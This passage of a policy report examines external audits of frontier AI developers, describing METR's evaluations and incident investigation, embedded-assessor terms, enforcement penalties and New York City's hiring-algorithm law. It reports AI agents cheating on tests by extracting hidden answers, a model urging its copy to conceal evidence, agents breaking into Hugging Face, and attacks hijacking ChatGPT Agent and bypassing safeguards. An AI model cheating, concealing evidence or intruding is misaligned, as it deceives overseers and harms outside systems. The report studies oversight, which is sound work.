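| FRONTIER Act verification (US bill) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Developer, verifier and Commerce Department; Attorney General on request |
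| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (EU) | AI Office | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | AI Office and its experts |
| Code of practice (EU) | Developer | Adequate access to the model for testing | Developer, evaluator and AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 74 (EU) | National authority | Documentation and data; source code as a last resort | National authority |

### Should audits be compulsory?

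A company that volunteers for an audit can choose the questions, limit the access and stop after a bad result. The companies with the most to hide can refuse altogether. If the law requires audits and gives auditors a right to materials, companies can't refuse the audit or withhold those materials legally. Compulsory audits also spare careful developers from bearing a cost that less careful rivals avoid. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party audits, as Saxena reported.

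Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies that Illinois covers. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold at most 0.12% of its revenue. A $1 million audit would cost it 0.2%. The burden would be heavier for a start-up covered by the FRONTIER Act with $60 million in revenue over three years, but such a company would have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

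Differences between state laws worry the industry more. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for a consistent national approach and warned that conflicting requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is reasonable for state AI laws in general but has less force for frontier audits, because only Illinois requires them and its law exempts smaller companies. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

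A better objection is that the auditing profession is not ready. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but frontier AI has nothing comparable to the standards accountants developed over decades. If the law creates demand before there are enough competent auditors, developers may buy cheap, perfunctory audits, and clean reports could give customers more confidence than is warranted.

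This is a better reason to start with modest audits and improve them, as Illinois's two-stage timetable partly allows, than to wait, since few people will train as auditors of frontier AI until someone has to hire them. But whoever reads a modest audit has to be able to recognise its limits. A state official could ask why an auditor had interviewed nobody or examined only two of twelve releases, provided the developer had not redacted those details from the state's copy.

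## What access have outside evaluators obtained in practice?

No American law yet requires developers to give outside auditors access, so what evaluators saw in 2026 depended almost entirely on the companies' consent. Developers let some evaluators use unreleased models, read the models' written reasoning and, in one case, study more than a thousand transcripts of a real incident. But the developers usually decided which questions evaluators could investigate, and they kept some control over which confidential facts became public.

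METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, carried out three engagements within a few months on quite different terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies, and a separate evaluation covers one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

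| | Frontier Risk Report | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | July incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from AI agents that four companies used internally | One model, mainly its ability to do software tasks | Seven questions about one incident |
| Time | One-month window, February to March | Published on 26 June | Six days on site in July and August |
| Material | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about use and monitoring | The model with and without its guardrails, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers |
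| Fee | None | None | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Control of publication | Companies could redact their own information but not veto the report | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies give METR access and free use of their models, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. A company that dislikes a report therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can still decline to take part next time.

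### Four companies and a silent exit

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to stop them.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then chose which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. This gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some of its reports for approval.

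In exchange, METR let any company withdraw silently at any time before the company approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but a fifth could have started and left without readers knowing. A company that received a bad private report would have had the most reason to leave, so reports written on these terms may make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledges other compromises. It objected only to significant redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A bank choosing between two developers would want such a comparison.

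### An evaluation OpenAI could have blocked

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before it could be published. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

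METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why an evaluator needs more than a score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

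OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour it had seen internally, including a case in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. Less than two weeks after the post appeared, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model began the July incident, and OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. The incident shows how little an evaluator can infer about a company's monitoring from the cases the company reports, though it doesn't refute METR's view, which concerned more systematic kinds of misalignment. METR had itself acknowledged the limits of what it could infer, saying that checking whether models were merely getting better at evading detection would require deep access to internal systems.

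### Evidence that only the reviewer saw

METR has reviewed some of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks from its models, with access to material the public cannot see. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

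METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for the redactions, they had made the company look better. People who read only the public version could not have allowed for this, because they could not tell whether the redacted passages were reassuring or alarming.

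A second case was harder for outsiders to assess. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate raised concerns across the field, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But other researchers have to take it largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could help other developers speed up, is plausible.

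In both cases METR published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, and it also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Reviewers who depend on a company's consent for access can still be critical, but the company decides how much of the supporting evidence anyone else can examine.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting its agents' role, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR lists the seven questions they agreed to answer:

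1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI put them to use internally or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others resembled ones that METR had recently proposed for any investigation of this kind, but the agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

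OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded related behaviour that had appeared in training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could describe the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but could not say whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them a third time, on 15 and 16 August. On that visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. The two sets overlapped and totalled about 1,300 transcripts,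 less than a quarter of which had been provided on the first visit.

They also tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The test is a good model for other auditors because it checks one set of records against another instead of relying on the company's assurance that it handed over everything.

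The investigators also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to wait for staff to provide the data they requested. Nine OpenAI researchers did speak to them in some depth.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. By the last visit, OpenAI let them use the model ten times as fast as on the first. The agents made mistakes, including one that overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, which nobody noticed for some time.

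GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR saw no sign that the model's analysis was deceptive, but was not confident that it could detect deception. This seems the most serious weakness of the investigation, since METR's main tool came from the company under examination and was itself under investigation. METR could have avoided this problem by using a rival's model only if OpenAI had been willing to let that model process its transcripts.

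### What OpenAI kept out of the report

The agreement entitled METR to publish an outline of the work's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed publication of 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. The investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

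METR says that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers of such a statement learn at least that someone independent saw the missing passages and thought them minor. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response.

METR thinks the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". Though no law required it to, OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and twice provided more data when they asked.

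Mother Jones was harsher in November, calling the investigation "not exactly a complete study" and arguing that an independent one would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what outsiders examine. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism doesn't depend on the lawsuit. METR admits that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions.

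Both views can be right about different parts of the agreement. Later investigators could reasonably ask for the same transcripts and repeat visits. They should be much less willing to accept a scope that excludes the company's safeguards and the months before the incident. An investigator appointed under a statute would also not have to wonder whether writing a blunt report would prevent them from writing another.

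### The government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depend on developers' consent for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. The agreements cover subjects on which governments have unusual expertise, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

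CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, CAISI's staff could take remote control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI might have dismissed the weaknesses after a brief test, which is a good argument for giving evaluators time.

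AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found one method that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI supplied those requests. This let AISI test what OpenAI was trying to block, but a list written by the developer will omit any dangers the developer has overlooked.

The playbook also reports that when AISI raised the budget for a model's attempts at simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator who has the right model but too little computing power may therefore understate how dangerous it is.

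### The dispute over who decides what to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access", and his company said they should have "editorial independence".

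OpenAI then published its principles for such work, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Assessors would examine the company's "safety cases", structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a particular activity. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions they had set themselves. The developer would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

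Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the company's consent. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

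Anthropic replied that Reuters's account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

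A right to approve a report gives a company more control than a right to redact it, because the company can delay the whole report or bargain over its conclusions. A company that can only redact has to identify particular facts to remove, and the evaluator can say that something is missing. The difference is smaller when "confidential" is defined broadly. As another of Reuters's sources pointed out, the information developers regard as vital intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

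In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic distinguishes between old and new partners. If it counts Faculty as new, it could have to approve the programme's first reports, even though Amodei had said the programme should be free of editorial control.

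More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter listing the evaluators' own minimum conditions, such as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### OpenAI's four assessors

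On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI provides | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after any redactions |
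| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | A report on released models only |

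(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.)

These terms give the assessors far more access than the public or ordinary customers have. Apollo will have six people on site for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study how the finished models behave and also how training affected them, which tests through an ordinary interface cannot show.

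But the assessors have less access than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

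Restrictions on conversations with employees are damaging because an assessor can request a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists, and an employee's casual mention of a worrying test may be the only way to learn of it. Apollo also cannot publish something based on an employee's remarks unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The AI blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*; they do allow Apollo to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it also lets the company keep an accurate tip out of the report if no document supports it.

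Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for further access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls its own report, except that OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more worrying because most of the agents in the July incident ran on a research model that was not intended for release. Under these terms, an assessor who had discovered the model's behaviour beforehand could not have told the public.

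Transluce will give an unredacted version of its report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work, so the committee can see what was redacted. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The terms METR published for the July investigation gave it no comparable route. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of OpenAI's own structure, so this arrangement protects better against an executive who hides bad news than against an organisation that prefers not to act on it.

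OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which thezvi reproduces, that the scope of METR's task is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR may still set its own priorities within the training run it examines. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is still waiting for agreement on its scope.

Thezvi welcomes the programme but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is largely true, although Transluce will see some safety case documents. The engagements are closer to model evaluations than to company audits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Goodfire comes closest to having that influence,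 since OpenAI's researchers will use its findings directly, but this also makes its work look more like consultancy than outside scrutiny.

The most useful thing the assessors obtained may be the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo calls a "meta-transparency" right. These descriptions let readers distinguish an assessor who looked and found nothing from one whom OpenAI did not allow to look. Transluce will record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

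### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the choice of assessors, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

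The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Boise State Public Radio reported that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July incident. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

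Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule while trying to give investigators what they needed. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator will probably be more careful about what they volunteer to the next one, and Apollo's rules on conversations give them further reason for caution.

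Balesni said that in the week of the dismissals, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. According to the account that thezvi quotes, Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak later called the promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise". Both have obvious reasons to criticise the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

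### The White House Accord

OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026, and independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. The commitments are voluntary, although Trump has called them "morally binding".

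On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The White House also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. They could sign contracts in December and settle the details later, but an auditor who has already agreed on a scope and a price may find it hard to ask for more access once the standards appear.

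The accord also omits most of what evaluators and companies argued about during the autumn. Reuters notes that the accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews, so it leaves open what an auditor may see, whom an auditor may interview and who may read the full report. OpenAI could present its four assessors as the outside auditors it promised, though none of them is assigned to audit the company as a whole. Another company could hire an accounting firm to check its paperwork and claim just as plausibly that it had complied.

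### Researchers with no agreement

Most researchers have no arrangement with a developer and can use a hosted model only as customers, under the customer terms. Customer access was enough for the doctors who tested ChatGPT Health, because they only had to ask it questions. It is riskier for researchers testing how easily a model's safeguards fail, since OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass them. The company could close a researcher's account mid-study or, in principle, sue.

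The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been documenting how closely its system could reproduce scenes from films, according to *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), which he wrote with Gary Marcus. Southen opened new accounts to continue the work.

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue them for this research, and under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already make similar promises to people who report software flaws.

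To address the risk that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues would limit the protection to good-faith work. They add that companies could let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance or hear appeals against suspensions. This would probably work for academics but would be less help to a researcher like Southen, who had no institution to vouch for the work.

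The proposal relied on companies to make these promises voluntarily, and no general American law seems to have replaced or reinforced them by early December 2026. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, declined to exempt research on generative AI from a federal law against bypassing technical locks. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own services, not from that law. An exemption would therefore not have prevented the account bans.

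The ban on retaliation in the EU code of practice is the closest thing to a safe harbour now in force. It protects only evaluators whom a signatory has accepted into its programme, so it excludes many of those who most need protection.

Researchers can test a model without the developer's cooperation if its weights are published. METR lists its tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having had "no company involvement". Anyone can download and run those models, so testers don't need an account that the developer could close. If the company behind a hosted model turns a researcher away, the researcher must either study only the questions its terms allow or break the terms and hope the company doesn't object.

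## Are audit and reporting duties enforced, and do they find anything?

Enforcement has been limited so far. The frontier AI laws are so new that no penalty under them seems to have become public by early December 2026, and New York City rarely enforced its older law on hiring algorithms. The False Claims Act, a US fraud law, has a stronger enforcement record, and contractors have paid millions of dollars under it for misstating their cybersecurity. Audits do find faults, but companies and regulators often fail to act on them.

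### What a company risks

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum | Who may bring the case | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 35 (EU) | A critical provider withholds documents, blocks an inspection or fails to report on its follow-up | 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months | Lead overseer | None published |
| NIS2, Article 34 (EU) | A large cloud or data-centre operator breaks its security or reporting duties | Set nationally, at no less than €10 million or 2% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authority or court | No known fine on a major cloud provider |
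| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | A developer of general-purpose models breaks its duties, refuses documents or access, or gives misleading information | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | None known; the power dates from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 99 (EU) | A provider of a high-risk system breaks its duties, or misleads an authority | €15 million or 3%; for misleading information, €7.5 million or 1% | National authority | Depends on the high-risk rules |
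| SB 53 (California) | A large developer fails to publish or report, makes false statements, or breaks its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | None known |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A large developer fails to report or makes false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Applies from January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Failures to publish or report, false statements, or breaking the framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
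| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Any breach of the transparency, audit or reporting rules | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in | Not law |

For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum penalty under the AI Act is €3 billion. Under DORA it is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. A $1 million penalty in California equals about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion a year. The state penalties would hurt a smaller developer more, but $1 million is still no more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for one AAL-2 audit, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the first fine.

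It is also unclear whether Illinois could fine a developer for withholding information from its auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the grounds for the large penalties, and obstructing the auditor is not among them. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary records cannot produce the report the law requires. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

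The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would fine developers for any breach of the section that gives auditors access, but it would fine no one else. An independent verification organisation that knowingly misrepresented its findings could lose its licence but would not be fined under the bill.

### When a false security claim becomes fraud

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly cheats it. "Knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring the truth. For example, the triage vendor might lie to the VA about meeting the security standard in its contract and then send an invoice. The invoice can count as a false claim if the lie was important to the VA's decision to pay, even if no intruder got in.

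Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf. The employee files the case in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes the case, and 25% to 30% if the whistleblower wins without it. The Act also protects whistleblowers against retaliation. An insider already knows which document to ask for, an advantage most auditors lack.

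Whistleblowers began all three of these cases, which the Justice Department settled in 2025:

- **MORSECORP, $4.6 million.** The defence contractor reported a score of 104 out of 110 on its compliance with NIST 800-171. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it corrected the record only in June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena.
- **Raytheon and Nightwing, $8.4 million.** The government alleged that Raytheon had used an internal network without a required security plan for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. A former director of engineering received about $1.5 million.
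- **Illumina, $9.8 million.** The government alleged that the company sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities and falsely claimed that the software met security standards.

An outside check changed MORSECORP's self-assessed score by 246 points, which shows how much self-assessment can miss. The other two settlements did not establish that the companies were liable. Settled cases also can't show how many contractors made similar claims that no one reported.

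The Act is not limited to cybersecurity, though none of the three cases concerned an AI model. If the vendor claimed in its bid that the assistant missed 2% of emergencies when it had measured 20% in its own tests, the VA could have a strong case. GSA could also have one if a contractor secretly trained a model on government data after promising not to. A developer that gave the vendor false test results could be liable too, because the Act covers anyone who causes another company to make a false claim.

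The Act is much less useful against a vendor that has made no measurable promise, so agencies that want to use it need specific promises in their contracts. A poor answer from the assistant does not show that the vendor lied, and a vendor that never tested the assistant has no results to misstate. The government's case also weakens if officials knew about a problem and kept paying, as may have happened after FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High despite gaps in the evidence.

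### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than any other duty to audit AI. The law covers employers in the city that use software to replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring or promotion. Each year, these employers must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

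The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

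*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

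This could not prove that any employer had broken the law, although it looks like widespread noncompliance. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so they cannot tell whether a missing report means that an employer uses no such tool, gives its output too little weight to be covered, has hidden the report, or has ignored the law.

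Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Similarly, a state that receives no incident reports from frontier developers cannot tell whether there were no incidents or developers interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit but declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

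An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad result. The city can fine it between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit would be evidence for the plaintiff. A law that requires companies to publish evidence against themselves needs either a larger penalty for not publishing or some legal protection for companies that do.

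In a longer search, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, which often automates some of the screening. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

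Missing data made even the favourable results hard to trust. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 40 ÷ 120, or about 0.33, and their impact ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have hidden a result below 0.8 in this way. They also criticised the use of test data and the way some audits combined results.

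### The audit of the enforcers

A December 2025 report by New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants seldom know how a tool affected their application, and those who wanted to complain could have had trouble doing so. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

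The city had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published, and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. City staff had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Both teams had the same public evidence, so the city most likely found fewer problems because it did not look carefully.

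In earlier testimony to the City Council, DCWP had described its approach as "education-first". After the Comptroller's report, it agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the Comptroller wanted the city to look for leads beyond complaints and examine why people rarely complained.

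The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, and that a new research division will have 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology. A council bill introduced in May would create an office to handle complaints about AI.

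These changes make serious enforcement more likely, but no penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public yet. The department has shown that it can pursue a large technology company under other laws, reaching a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay in September 2026. DoorDash must also set up a system that lets workers send trip data directly to the department. A similar system for hiring tools would give the city evidence that does not depend on what employers choose to publish.

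### Europe's audits of large platforms

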